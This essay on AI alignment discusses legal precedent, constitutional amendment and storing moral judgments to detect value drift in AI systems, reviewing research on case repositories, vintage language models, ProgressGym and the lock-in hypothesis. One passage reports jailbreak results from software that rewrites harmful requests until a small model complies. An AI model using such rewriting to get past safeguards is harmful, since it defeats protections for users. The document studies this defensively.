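*Roe v. Wade* (1973) had recognised a constitutional right to abortion. *Casey* kept *Roe*'s central rule, that states could not ban abortion before viability, the point at which a foetus can survive outside the womb. Mississippi then banned most abortions after 15 weeks, well before viability. In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), five justices upheld the ban and overruled both decisions. Chief Justice John Roberts would have upheld the ban without overruling *Roe* entirely, and three justices dissented.

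The majority argued that a right the Constitution doesn't mention must be deeply rooted in the nation's history, and that in 1868 most states treated abortion as a crime throughout pregnancy. Breyer, Sotomayor and Kagan replied in a joint dissent that the men who ratified the Fourteenth Amendment did not regard women as equals. They thought the amendment's framers had stated liberty and equality in general terms so that later generations could apply them better.

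According to NAAG, the association of American state attorneys general, the majority found that five factors weighed "strongly in favor of overruling". The dissenters considered much the same factors and reached the opposite conclusion.

| Question | Majority | Dissent |
|---|---|---|
| Was the old reasoning good? | No. *Roe* relied on mistaken history and set out detailed rules like a legislature's. | Yes. It followed from earlier decisions on contraception, marriage and control of one's body. |
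| Was the rule workable? | No. Courts couldn't agree on when a restriction was an "undue burden". | Yes. Judges apply general standards like this all the time. |
| How does it affect other law? | Abortion cases had distorted other rules, such as those on who may sue. | Overruling *Roe* endangers other rights that have the same basis. |
| Did people rely on it? | Not in a concrete way. They can quickly adjust their plans. | Yes. For 50 years, women had planned their education, work and families around it. |
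| Had anything changed? | Nothing had to. A decision can be badly wrong from the start. | No change in law or fact had undermined *Roe*. |

Both sides also cited *Brown* in their support. The majority compared *Roe* with *Plessy* and asked whether the dissenters thought the country had needed half a century of segregation before the Court could correct itself. The dissenters said they did not, and cited a 1943 decision in which the Court reversed itself after only three years, partly because individual justices had changed their minds. In *Dobbs*, they argued, the law had changed only "because the composition of this Court has changed". They added that *Brown* had protected a right, whereas *Dobbs* took one away. Opponents of abortion would answer that *Dobbs* let states protect the unborn, so the dissenters' distinction assumes an answer to the moral question.

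The day after the decision, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, argued that much of the debate depended on how bad one thought *Roe* was. That seems right. The list required both sides to state their reasons and answer the same questions, but it could not settle the disagreement. But precedent does sometimes bind judges. In 2020 Roberts voted to strike down a Louisiana abortion law because the Court had struck down a nearly identical Texas law four years earlier. He had dissented in the Texas case and still believed it was wrongly decided.

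In a more recent reversal, the Court narrowed a precedent before overruling it. *Humphrey's Executor* (1935) let Congress protect the heads of some independent agencies from being fired by the president. The Court narrowed that ruling during Donald Trump's first term, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). In June 2026 it overruled what remained by six votes to three, with Roberts writing, "If anything more is left of Humphrey's, the Court overrules it".

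The majority again found that every factor favoured overruling, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. *Humphrey's* had treated the Federal Trade Commission's work as partly legislative and partly judicial, while the justices in 2026 considered its modern work executive. *A President Unbound*, an article in the California Law Review, objects that the Court gave precedent "little, if any, weight". If a majority finds that every factor supports overruling each time it wants to overrule, the factors mostly describe a choice the judges made for other reasons.

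People who store moral judgments could record the reasons and dissents too, as courts do. The majority in *Plessy* published its reasons and Harlan published his objections, so later judges could identify a false claim in the majority's reasoning and find an alternative in Harlan's dissent. If a panel stores only "approve" or "refuse", its successors can't tell whether the answer depended on a mistake.

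### Changing the text, and clauses nobody may change

Changing the US Constitution's text takes far more than five votes. Under Article V, two-thirds of both houses of Congress can propose an amendment, as can a convention requested by two-thirds of the state legislatures. Three-quarters of the states, now 38 of 50, must then ratify it. Any 13 states can block a change, and the 13 smallest have about 4% of the population. The country has adopted 27 amendments, the most recent in 1992.

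These thresholds protect the text from a temporary majority. They also lead people who want change to turn to the Court, which can change the law without an amendment, as it did in *Brown* and *Dobbs*. Amendments can correct the Court as well. The Fourteenth Amendment reversed *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), which held that black Americans could not be citizens, but it was adopted only after a civil war.

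Most of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, is easier to amend. A two-thirds vote in each chamber of parliament is enough, and parliament has amended the text more than 60 times. But Article 79(3) forbids any amendment that affects the division of the country into states, the states' role in making laws, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20. Those principles include human dignity, democracy and the rule of law.

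The best argument for such a clause comes from 1933, when more than two-thirds of the German parliament voted for the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's government make laws by itself, even laws that departed from the constitution. The government had arrested or driven away the communist deputies and surrounded the rest with stormtroopers, yet it could present the result as lawful. An unamendable clause can't stop people who are willing to use force, but it denies them the appearance of legality and gives judges and officials a legal reason to refuse. It can also preserve the means of correcting other mistakes, since voters who abolish elections may never be able to reverse that decision.

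American history supplies the best argument against making provisions unamendable. Article V of the Constitution barred any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress ban the import of slaves. In 1861, Congress approved an amendment that would have barred any later amendment from giving it power over slavery in the states. A few states ratified it before the Civil War made it irrelevant. Its sponsors hoped to keep the country from breaking up, but the amendment would have permanently protected slavery, the country's worst injustice.

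The meaning of a legal text can change even if its wording is fixed. Germany's unamendable guarantee of human dignity was in force in 1957, when the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the law that made sex between men a crime. Parliament repealed the last of that law in 1994 and annulled convictions under it in 2017. The guarantee hadn't prevented the injustice, but it didn't stop parliament from correcting it. Dignity is such a broad principle that later generations could apply it differently, but that breadth also gave a great deal of power to whoever interpreted it.

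An unamendable clause is easiest to defend when it protects people's ability to find and correct errors through elections, independent courts and free criticism. Making the answer to a particular moral question unamendable is much riskier, because the people who choose that answer may be wrong. Article 146 of Germany's Basic Law also provides a way to replace unamendable clauses, by letting the German people freely adopt a new constitution.

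### Storing cases for AI systems

Some AI researchers have borrowed directly from the courts. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) uses the term "legal alignment" for guiding AI systems with legal rules, principles and methods. Several projects in this field store decided cases as well as rules.

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) described an early design in *Case Repositories*. They collected 33 questions that people might ask an AI system about the law, many from Reddit. In six workshops, 20 legal experts discussed which kinds of answer would be appropriate, from a refusal to specific advice, and which facts would change their minds. For a question about a mobile game that sells user data, one such fact was whether children play it. GPT-4 then wrote variations of each question that differed in those facts. The researchers planned to have members of the public edit the variations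 and rate possible answers on five-point scales.

The variations can show where a judgment changes. If the public accepts detailed advice about a game for adults but not about the same game for children, comparing the two answers shows that the audience's age matters, which neither answer shows alone. The researchers planned to add questions as they came up but set out no rule for overruling an old answer.

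Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, tested whether past decisions guide people and models better than written rules do. They used three Reddit communities deciding whether to remove comments and two sets of people rating how toxic posts were. For each new item, the software found up to 15 similar past cases. A person or a language model then marked which were true precedents, and the final decision followed from those.

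In four of the five groups, this matched the group's own decisions significantly more often than applying its written guidelines did. The gains were 16 to 23 percentage points for people and 21 to 33 for language models. In those four groups, when people saw the past cases but could decide freely, they did not do significantly better than with the guidelines. In the fifth group, a Reddit community where people ask whether they have behaved badly, only the non-binding version helped people significantly.

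So binding precedents often make decisions more consistent with a group's earlier ones. But the experiment counted those earlier decisions as correct, so if a community had been unfairly removing comments from foreigners, a method that copied this would have scored well.

### Rules that different judges read differently

AI models can disagree about what written rules require. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's 2023 constitution and asked five open-weight models whether real chatbot answers complied with them. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For a rule about desiring only humanity's benefit, this happened in more than 85% of them.

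They measured disagreement with entropy. If p is the share of judges who give a particular verdict, then

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where the sum runs over the possible verdicts. When five judges agree, H is 0. A split of four to one gives 0.72, and three to two gives 0.97.

Courts reduce this disagreement with canons of interpretation, such as reading a general term broadly. He and colleagues wrote 12 instructions based on these canons and tested them on the five most disputed rules, using 5,000 conversations. Giving all five models the same instruction usually brought their verdicts closer, but the best instruction varied by rule.

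The other remedy was to rewrite the rules. Here a single model judged each answer under all 12 instructions. One rule required answers to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery. The new version only forbade answers that "promote or condone" them, and average entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027.

That looks like a great improvement, but the new rule also demands less. A soup recipe doesn't oppose torture, so judges could reasonably disagree about whether it obeyed the original rule. The recipe plainly obeys the new one, but so does an answer that describes torture with indifference. Most of the seven people who compared the two versions saw no substantial change in meaning. He and colleagues acknowledge that consistent judgments may still differ from what the rule's drafters intended. A developer could check for this by applying both versions to stored cases, including some in which silence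 would be wrong.

### What stored decisions do to a model

In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) give some evidence on combining cases with rules. They trained small models on safety reasoning based either on detailed rules or on a few simple rules with example cases, then attacked the models with software that rewrites harmful requests until a model complies. Against a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the attacks succeeded 44% of the time without this training, 38% after training with detailed rules, and 30% after training with simple rules and cases. For Deepthought-8B, another small model, the figures were 84%, 80% and 79%, so the advantage of cases was slight.

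Cases can also mislead. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models a written policy, a borderline case such as a refund request, and three very similar past cases. In one example, a customer wanted a refund for a computer game that had lost its online mode after an update. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash refused all six times when the past cases ended in refusal, and approved all six times when the researchers changed only those recorded decisions to approval.

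Across 65 borderline requests, the same change raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 42 points on average and GPT-5.6 Luna's by 33. The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. With the decisions removed, DeepSeek approved requests 26 points less often when shown cases that deserved approval than when shown cases that didn't, perhaps because the requests looked weak in comparison. The effect of the recorded decisions fell to 9 points when the past cases resembled a different request under the same policy.

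A wrong answer in a store of cases can therefore spread to new decisions. Yao and colleagues reversed a quarter of the stored decisions, then tested a remedy in which another model call decides each stored case again from its facts and replaces the recorded verdict. By their planned measure, the remedy reduced the resulting shift by an estimated 31% to 50%, short of their goal of 70%. The results were uncertain enough that the true reduction could be zero. A later analysis that separated the checking model's own mistakes from the reversed decisions gave better results.

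If a successor decides a hybrid anchor's old cases again and overwrites the stored answers, the store will reflect the successor's values and can no longer be used to detect drift in them. Keepers would need to save the original answers separately and treat each new verdict as a proposal to overrule the original.

Amending the rules may not be enough to change a model's judgments either. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 AI judges and found that they seldom changed their verdicts when a new definition of safety conflicted with their existing view. The refund experiment doesn't contradict this, because it used requests that DeepSeek found difficult to decide. A developer that amends a rule should therefore check that its automated judges' verdicts change in the cases the amendment was meant to affect.

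## Language models trained on old texts: what a past standard would have rejected

If people in 1800 or 1900 had stored their moral judgments as a check on later generations, that check would have ruled out some changes that most people now consider great improvements. Yudkowsky illustrates this by guessing how a judge from 1800 would see modern America. Researchers can now go a little beyond guesswork, because in 2025 and 2026 several groups released language models trained only on text from before a certain date.

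### A model from 1930 and a model from 2026

Talkie, one of the largest of these models, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on English text published before 1931. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) collected moral verdicts from talkie and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 12 questions from long-running opinion surveys. In 1936, for instance, Gallup asked whether people approved of a married woman earning money if her husband could support her. The researchers turned each question into a sentence for the models to complete with a verdict and a reason. They sampled each model many times and gave priority to the position that appeared most often.

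If the two models took opposite sides on 10 of the 12 questions, a developer who had stored talkie's answers and tested GPT-5.5 against them would find disagreement on 83% of the cases. That figure would be a poor measure of how much the models disagree about morality as a whole. The researchers chose the 12 questions from about 420, looking for moral questions that mattered in both periods, and surveys rarely include questions on which almost everyone agrees, such as whether it is wrong to poison a neighbour's well. If a set of 500 cases contained these 12 and 488 on which the models agreed, the same ten disagreements would come to 2%.

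### Keeping later text out

To build the model described in *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) collected 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. All of it came from paper, so software had to read scanned pages, and it made errors. Models trained on the uncorrected text learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer AI-based software reads scans more accurately, but it sometimes inserts modern facts.

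Other groups have chosen other dates and languages. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM on English text from 1700 to 1913. *GPT-1905* uses text that stops just before Einstein's theory of relativity. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) is in Classical Chinese, and *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents models trained on Polish text from before 1918.

Text written after the cutoff date still gets into the training data. An early version of talkie correctly named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936, and the 13-billion-parameter version can give details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues traced one cause to their largest source, which sometimes dates a journal by the year it began. Later volumes of journals founded before 1913 therefore passed their filter, and TypewriterLM was trained on text about the Civil Rights Act of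 1964.

To measure such leaks, Luo and colleagues asked the models about historical events. The leakiest version of TypewriterLM correctly described and dated only 0.1% of the events after its cut-off, but also only 6.2% of the events before it, many of which it had presumably read about. A model that recalls so little could have read a lot of modern text without this test revealing it. Leaked values are even harder to detect. If a model gives a tolerant answer about divorce, it may have learned this from a journal of the 1960s or from an unusually tolerant writer of 1905.

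Training a model to hold a conversation adds another modern influence. Levine and colleagues began with examples from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate talkie's answers, and trained talkie further on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this makes talkie's behaviour less true to the period. Luo and colleagues were stricter, allowing only answers made from the words of an old source passage plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this". Even so, Claude wrote the first 1,000 questions to go with those answers.

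Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin", which has the same design as talkie but was trained on the modern web. Comparing talkie with this twin would be fairer than comparing it with GPT-5.5, which differs in size and training as well as in the date of its text.

### Whose judgments survive

Digital Humanities Now's *Are “Vintage LLMs” the start of a new humanistic field?* (2026) points out that a model's cut-off date is only where its training text ends. A model with a 1930 cut-off therefore does not give the views of 1930. Most of TypewriterLM's text comes from the 19th century, so its answer to a question about marriage may reflect the views of 1850 more than those of 1913. A panel that recorded its answers in 1913 would not have this problem.

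The writers were also unusual in that they could read and write, found publishers, and wrote books that libraries kept. Nearly 98% of TypewriterLM's text comes from Harvard's library collections. Much of the American South made it illegal to teach enslaved people to read, so very few of them could leave a written judgment on slavery.

Abolitionists and slaveholders published in the same years, and a model trained on both can produce either side's arguments. Suppose 70 of 100 sampled answers defend slavery. Researchers who keep only the most common answer will record that people in 1850 approved of slavery and discard the other 30 answers. Harlan's dissent in *Plessy* would have been lost in the same way if the Supreme Court had published only majority opinions.

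In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) built a test that accounts for such disagreements. Its 866 questions come from 187 texts published between 1831 and 1930, and each question specifies a context, often a particular kind of writer. One asks how the Indian nationalist Baman Das Basu would have judged, in 1922, the British official Thomas Macaulay's importance to Western education in India. Basu credited Indians themselves, whereas a colonial government report of 1882 credited Macaulay.

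Talkie did best among the open models when the researchers measured which of several answers each model rated most probable. But on questions that required writing from a particular social position, it rated the authentic answer most probable only 25% of the time, compared with 14% for its modern twin. Random guessing would score between 12.5% and 25%, since each question had one right answer and three to seven wrong ones. When the models had to write their own answers, talkie could not match commercial models, and no model was fully convincing.

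Asking a modern model to imitate the past has its own problems. *Chronologic* cites earlier work in which people could tell real historical passages from AI imitations when shown the two side by side. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) used 250 passages from 1905 to 1914 on subjects that people now understand differently. One describes a richly coloured sunrise on the moon, because its author had never seen a photograph of a world without air.

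For now, these models are better for exploring what people might have said than for establishing what they judged. A keeper who wants a reliable record should also store the original documents.

### Early GPT-3 as a baseline

An AI model can become a historical record within a few years. In *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*, Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues (2026) offer GPT-3 outputs from 2021 as a baseline for judging later models. OpenAI had not yet given that version much safety training. When the researchers asked it to summarise texts from various cultures, its summaries often changed the values expressed. A feminist argument by Simone de Beauvoir became dating advice, and a humanitarian appeal by Angela Merkel became a call for immigration control. The researchers call this value drift, although they compared a summary with its source rather than a model with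 its predecessor.

The original GPT-3 no longer exists, so nobody can ask it new questions or check whether it would repeat its old answers. The recorded answers may also come from more than one version. In July 2021, during the second round of tests, Johnson and colleagues noticed that the responses had improved significantly. Developers who want a usable baseline therefore have to keep the model itself and record which version gave each answer.

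### ProgressGym: moral change as a test

In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to teach AI systems how human values change, because they worried that systems trained on today's opinions would reinforce those opinions and prevent further moral progress. They collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022 and trained two models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, for each of the nine centuries.

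These 18 models are poor records of their centuries because each started as Llama 3, which had already been trained on modern text, and because a modern model cleaned the old documents and translated them into modern English. They still show some influence of the period. On the question of God and the king, the 13th-century model's answer described the king as accountable to God, while the 21st-century model's answer was that it depends on the culture.

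To compare values, the researchers put 5,104 questions to each model and condensed the answers into 19 scores. They then calculated the cosine similarity between two models' scores, which is 1 if the scores are in the same proportions. There were three tasks:

- In PG-Follow, an AI system receives the preferences of each century's model in turn and has to match them.
- In PG-Predict, it also has to come close to the values of later centuries.
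- In PG-Coevolve, its answers help to train the simulated humans, and the score measures how close those humans come to later values.

The simplest method, called lifelong alignment, retrains the system on each century's preferences. Extrapolative alignment trains it on a forecast instead. Suppose the preference between two answers was −1 in one century, meaning that people preferred the second answer, and +1 in the next. A straight line gives +3 for the century after that, so the software includes the example three times in the training data. A more elaborate version fits a curve to three centuries and forecasts two centuries ahead.

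The table gives the scores for systems trained each century from their previous version using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

| Method | PG-Follow (maximum 8) | PG-Predict (maximum 45) | PG-Coevolve (maximum 45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelong | 7.03 | 31.68 | 36.65 |
| Straight-line forecast | 6.95 | 31.33 | 36.54 |
| Curved forecast | 6.68 | 30.07 | 38.96 |

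Forecasting did not help in the first two tasks, even though the second was about prediction. In PG-Coevolve, the curved forecast came first, but it only narrowly beat the lifelong method, which scored 38.65 with a different training technique. The researchers used only the smaller models and described the results as exploratory. It is also unclear how good a score of 31.68 is. The researchers found that some basic moral attitudes were very similar in all nine centuries, so a system that never changed might also score well, but they did not report a score for such a system.

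These results from 2024 are now mainly of historical interest. Researchers could repeat the tasks with models trained without text from the modern web, though such models do not yet cover nine centuries. Researchers would also have to reconsider the scoring rule, which has a more fundamental problem.

For PG-Predict and PG-Coevolve, the software takes each century, finds the highest similarity to that century or any later one, and adds up the results. Similarities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 to three successive centuries give a score of 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.7. The same similarities in reverse order give 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 = 2.4. This rule treats whatever came later as progress, although Qiu and colleagues say they made no assumptions about the direction of moral progress. If a society had gone from toleration to persecution, anticipating the persecution would have raised a system's score.

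Forecasts of this kind also only extend existing trends. A forecast based on several centuries in which nearly everyone accepted slavery would predict that people will go on accepting it. The researchers acknowledge that their approach has trouble with new moral ideas, which seem to have driven much past progress.

### When people learn their values from AI

A stored record from before people used AI could also be useful because it predates a feedback loop described by Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. They argue that AI systems learn opinions from people, repeat them with apparent authority, and then learn the reinforced opinions again. Eventually, a population could become firmly attached to a false belief.

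In their mathematical model, one AI system and N − 1 users try to estimate an unknown number from noisy measurements. The AI system combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result. Each user treats the report as independent evidence, although it already includes that user's own belief. If the AI system gives each user's belief a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the report a weight of λ₂, every round trip multiplies the influence of an old belief by

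(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

If this factor is 0.9, an early error shrinks to about 0.5% of its original influence after 50 round trips. If it is 1.1, the influence grows 117-fold. New measurements arrive at a steady rate, too slowly to correct the error, so the group becomes increasingly certain of a wrong number. With 100 users, this happens when both weights are above 0.1. The model leaves out fact-checking and conversations between users, either of which might break the loop. Moral questions may also have no true value for the group to estimate.

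The researchers then simulated 100 people with a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano. The simulated people discussed topics such as population decline with an AI authority that drew its opinions from theirs. On all four topics they ended up near one extreme. In one case their average position moved from about 0.5 to about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, which simple averaging would not produce. But the participants were all copies of one model with instructions about how far to trust the authority, so this is weak evidence about real people.

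The real-world data came from WildChat, which records a year of conversations between 167,062 users and ChatGPT models. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts in users' messages and measured how closely related those concepts were, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. Diversity fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose with GPT-3.5-turbo. The trend turned downwards after all three of the model updates they could examine. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures pointed to a loss of diversity after updates, but only two of these results were statistically significant.

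This evidence is suggestive, though people may have started asking about different topics without changing their beliefs. If the feedback is real, a panel in 2040 might agree almost unanimously because its members had all consulted the same system. A developer could compare the panel's conclusions with judgments recorded before such systems existed. Chatbots could not have influenced those older judgments, though the comparison would not show who was right.

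### Why a frozen set can look worse than it was

People who argue against freezing moral judgments usually cite slavery, votes for women or laws against homosexuality. These are strong examples, but people choose them because they already approve of the outcomes.

The experiment with talkie shows how easily this happens. Yakura and colleagues had 240 people talk to either talkie or GPT-5.5 and predict its moral verdicts. Those who talked to talkie often asked about women, race, homosexuality and immigration, apparently looking for differences from the present. Afterwards, their rating of how much people a century ago valued being kind and honest fell from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale. In the GPT-5.5 group, it fell from 5.54 to 5.39. The researchers say the choice of topics may explain part of the difference.

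Suppose a society changed its answers to 100 moral questions over a century, 60 for the better and 40 for the worse. Judgments stored before the changes would have ruled out all 100, and would have been right to rule out 40. Someone who remembers only 18 of the improvements and 2 of the declines would conclude that the stored judgments were right in only 10% of cases.

Comparing only the first and last years also hides mistakes that were later corrected. If people rejected a practice in 1900, accepted it in 1940 and rejected it again in 2000, the answers from 1900 and 2000 match, but a comparison with stored judgments from 1900 would have raised a justified alarm in 1940.

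A stored set of judgments could have caught many of history's changes for the worse. Around 1790, many Virginian politicians called slavery an evil, even while they owned slaves, but in 1837 Senator John C. Calhoun of South Carolina called it "a positive good". After the Civil War, Congress guaranteed black men the vote, but Southern states later took it away in practice. In Louisiana, the number of registered black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904. In September 1939, President Roosevelt appealed to the warring countries not to bomb civilians, but in March 1945 American bombers killed roughly 100,000 people in Tokyo in one night.

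German doctors began killing disabled patients in 1939, which judgments from 1900 about a doctor's duties would almost certainly have ruled out. Judgments from 1900 might have been much less help against the persecution of Jews, because German texts from around that time contained plenty of antisemitism, and a model trained on them would probably reproduce it. The Polish models in *Wieszcz-XIX* are likely to reproduce antisemitism too.

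This list also depends on present standards. If people today are wrong about something, they will count a justified objection from the past as a false alarm. A farmer in 1900 might have been appalled to see hens kept for life in cages that give each bird about a sheet of paper's worth of space. Whether that objection counts for or against the farmer's judgment depends on whether one thinks the cages are acceptable.

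It also matters whose judgments the keepers stored. The end of slavery would have been acceptable under a set written by Quaker abolitionists in 1790, but not under one written by slave traders. A single set can also contradict itself. People who talked to talkie often noticed that its answers endorsed equality in general but denied it to particular groups. In a stored set with the same contradiction, one answer would have supported votes for women and another would have counted against them.

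## Telling drift from moral learning when the two halves disagree

Moral judgments stored in 1900 would have conflicted with later ones both when women won the vote and when German doctors began killing disabled patients. Counting the changed judgments wouldn't have shown which change was the improvement.

Laboratories, testers and judges have sometimes found out which side of a disagreement was wrong. When they did, they had evidence beyond the two conflicting results.

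| Disagreement | Further evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| BIPM's working standards and their recorded masses | The prototype, unused for 22 years | The records were wrong |
| The Canadian and German kilograms | A review of every step at PTB | PTB found a software error |
| Reading scores of 1984 and 1986 | A bridge study in 1988 | Most of the fall came from the test |
| *Plessy* and *Brown* | A false factual claim in the reasons for *Plessy* | Almost all legal theorists accept *Brown* |
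| The metal kilogram and its copies | None, since weighing gives only differences | Nobody knows which of them changed |
| *Roe* and *Dobbs* | None that both sides accepted | Five justices decided |

The software error and the false claim in *Plessy* are especially good evidence because each helps explain why one side reached its answer, which a count of how many people or laboratories agree can't do. Evidence this clear is rare in moral disputes, but keepers can at least start by removing the mismatches that have nothing to do with values.

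### Ordinary causes

Suppose a panel answers 1,000 cases in 2026. In 2046 a developer applies the conclusions of a new deliberation to the same cases and gets a different answer on 85 of them.

Some of the 85 disagreements may be misreadings. If software shortens each case before people discuss it, it may drop a detail such as a patient's request not to hear the diagnosis. Readers who haven't seen either answer can check for this by comparing the short version with the original. If this check removes 12 cases, 73 remain.

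Words also change their meaning. In a novel from 1900, "making love" to a woman means courting her, so a modern reader could badly misjudge a stored rule that uses the phrase. The panel can't know which of its words will change, but it can describe each case in two or three ways. If the descriptions no longer seem to mean the same thing, later readers will know that something is wrong. This check removes another 6 cases.

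The panel and the deliberation can both be right if the facts have changed. For example, the panel may have let a doctor keep quiet about a disease that nobody could treat in 2026, and by 2046 there may be a cure. The developer can check for this by rerunning the deliberation with the facts of 2026 to see whether it returns the panel's answer, which it does in 9 cases.

Noise also causes mismatches. If chance alone flips the deliberation's answer in 2% of cases, it produces about 20 of them. The developer can repeat the deliberation with new participants, and a chance flip has only a 2% chance of happening again. This removes 18 more cases and leaves 40. Nobody can repeat the original panel, so the record should also include its votes, because a case it decided by 26 to 24 could easily have gone the other way.

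In *The Hard Part Is ∆*, Hughes and Nguyen (2026) reduce this kind of sorting to one question: "Would better measurement collapse this conflict?" They apply it to conflicts between two values inside an AI system, such as truthfulness and tact when it gives a patient bad news. They would rerun the case with better evidence, then with narrower uncertainty, and finally test whether the system's scores track the values they stand for. If the conflict disappears, engineers should fix the measurement. If it persists, it is a moral conflict and needs an explicit policy. When the system is unsure which kind of conflict it has, it treats the conflict as moral and records its uncertainty.

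That default makes sense for a hybrid anchor because having a person review a measurement fault wastes an hour, which is less harmful than what may happen if an engineer treats a moral disagreement as a fault and deletes a warning. But Hughes and Nguyen offer only a toy set of test prompts, and a conflict can persist because the measurements are still too poor. Even if the sorting works, the developer learns only that the remaining 40 cases are about values, and still has to find out whose values went wrong.

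### Putting the stored answers first

Some people would distrust any change in values. In *value deathism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov argues against Ben Goertzel and Robin Hanson. Goertzel, an AI researcher, expects human values to keep evolving along with AI. Hanson, an economist, thinks it is acceptable, if not ideal, for our descendants' values to differ from ours. Nesov compares them to people who believe death is unavoidable and persuade themselves it is good. A change in values may be hard to prevent and still be a loss. If future agents pursue other values, the future will be worse by present standards than it could have been, whether the change came suddenly or over centuries.

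If something has corrupted the people or systems that run a hybrid anchor's procedure, they will probably approve of the result, so only a judgment made before the corruption can reveal it.

One reader objected that a different verdict need not mean different values. Our ancestors disapproved of lending money at interest, but might change their minds if they saw how well loans work in a modern economy. Another wanted future decisions to come from people who had seen what the future was like. A third pointed out that "our values" could mean those of educated modern Westerners or the few that all civilisations have shared, such as not stabbing someone who has just saved your life. Keepers could accept this distinction and strictly protect only the shared values.

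Forum members also argued about whether preserved values can still develop. Supporters of preservation said they can, because present morality already includes views about which changes would be improvements. They compared morality to a long computer program, and current opinions to what people have worked out so far about its output. Those opinions change as people work out more of the same program's output, whereas drift would change the program itself.

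An opponent replied that people can improve themselves by their own standards at every step and still end up far from anything they wanted at the start. As with a chain of successors, someone would have to check the final result against the original program, but nobody has a copy of it.

The comparison also reveals a weakness in any stored set of judgments, since two programs can print the same first 1,000 numbers and then diverge. One participant imagined aliens who change how humans respond to moral arguments but leave people's current opinions alone. Nobody would notice, and people would still give the stored answer in all 1,000 cases.

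The argument for preservation applies to whatever standard people use to recognise improvements. The panel's stored answers are a partial record of that standard and contain mistakes, so the argument doesn't justify obeying them in every dispute.

### Putting the procedure first

Others treat the stored answers as evidence, which better evidence can outweigh. A judgment's history can be a reason to discount it. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, describe a person who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia and then learns that someone gave them a pill designed to cause this belief. The belief may still be true (one species does grow there), but the person no longer has a good reason to hold it.

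Some philosophers argue that evolution gives us reason to doubt our moral beliefs, because natural selection favoured beliefs that helped people survive and reproduce, whether or not they were true. The argument may apply to one belief, such as that human suffering matters more than that of other animals, or to every moral belief. Dale and Saad stress that its soundness is extremely controversial.

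Keepers can use ordinary history in the same way. If a panel of husbands ruled that a wife's wages belong to her husband, their financial interest explains the ruling whether or not it was right, so keepers can discard it as evidence. Discarding it doesn't prove the opposite, and the question still has to be settled by other evidence.

The procedure has a history too. Dale and Saad note that if evolution favoured certain ideas of fairness because they helped people cooperate, that may affect which procedures are fair. A deliberation in 2046 could have a more obvious problem if, for example, every participant prepared with an assistant made by the company whose model is being tested. Keepers who investigate only the old panel will always find reasons to side with the new one. And if the procedure always overrides the stored judgments, a faction that gains control of it faces no other obstacle.

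### Letting either side give way

A third group of philosophers lets neither side always override the other. Their best-known model comes from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1999), which looks for the principles of a just society. Rawls imagines people choosing principles without knowing whether they are rich or poor, so that nobody can tailor the rules to their own advantage. He then checks the principles against judgments that people hold with confidence, such as that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust. Rawls calls these judgments "provisional fixed points". People are much less sure how wealth should be distributed, so the principles may guide them on that question.

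When the principles contradict a judgment treated as a fixed point, people can change the conditions of the imaginary choice or give up the judgment. They go back and forth until principles and judgments match, a state Rawls calls reflective equilibrium. A new argument or case can upset it.

Suppose a deliberation concludes that an AI assistant should help adults carry out any informed choice that harms nobody else. This principle fits most of the stored cases but contradicts one in which the panel forbade helping a man sell his kidney. The keepers could add an exception for people in desperate need of money or decide that the panel was wrong, and Rawls offers no formula for choosing between the two.

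According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, philosophers disagree about how much weight initial judgments deserve. Catherine Elgin gives them a weak presumption in their favor, because people could otherwise make their views fit together by ignoring whatever doesn't fit. Michael DePaul gives them no presumption, so that a person can undergo a complete moral conversion. Both allow later judgments to override earlier ones. An older version of the entry contrasts reflective equilibrium with views that treat either particular judgments or principles as fixed.

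Norman Daniels added that when people defend a moral principle with a broader theory, such as a theory of what a person is, the theory should have some support apart from the judgments that already support the principle. Otherwise they count the same evidence twice. The same problem arises in a hybrid anchor if a developer adjusts the deliberation until it matches the stored cases, because the match then adds no evidence.

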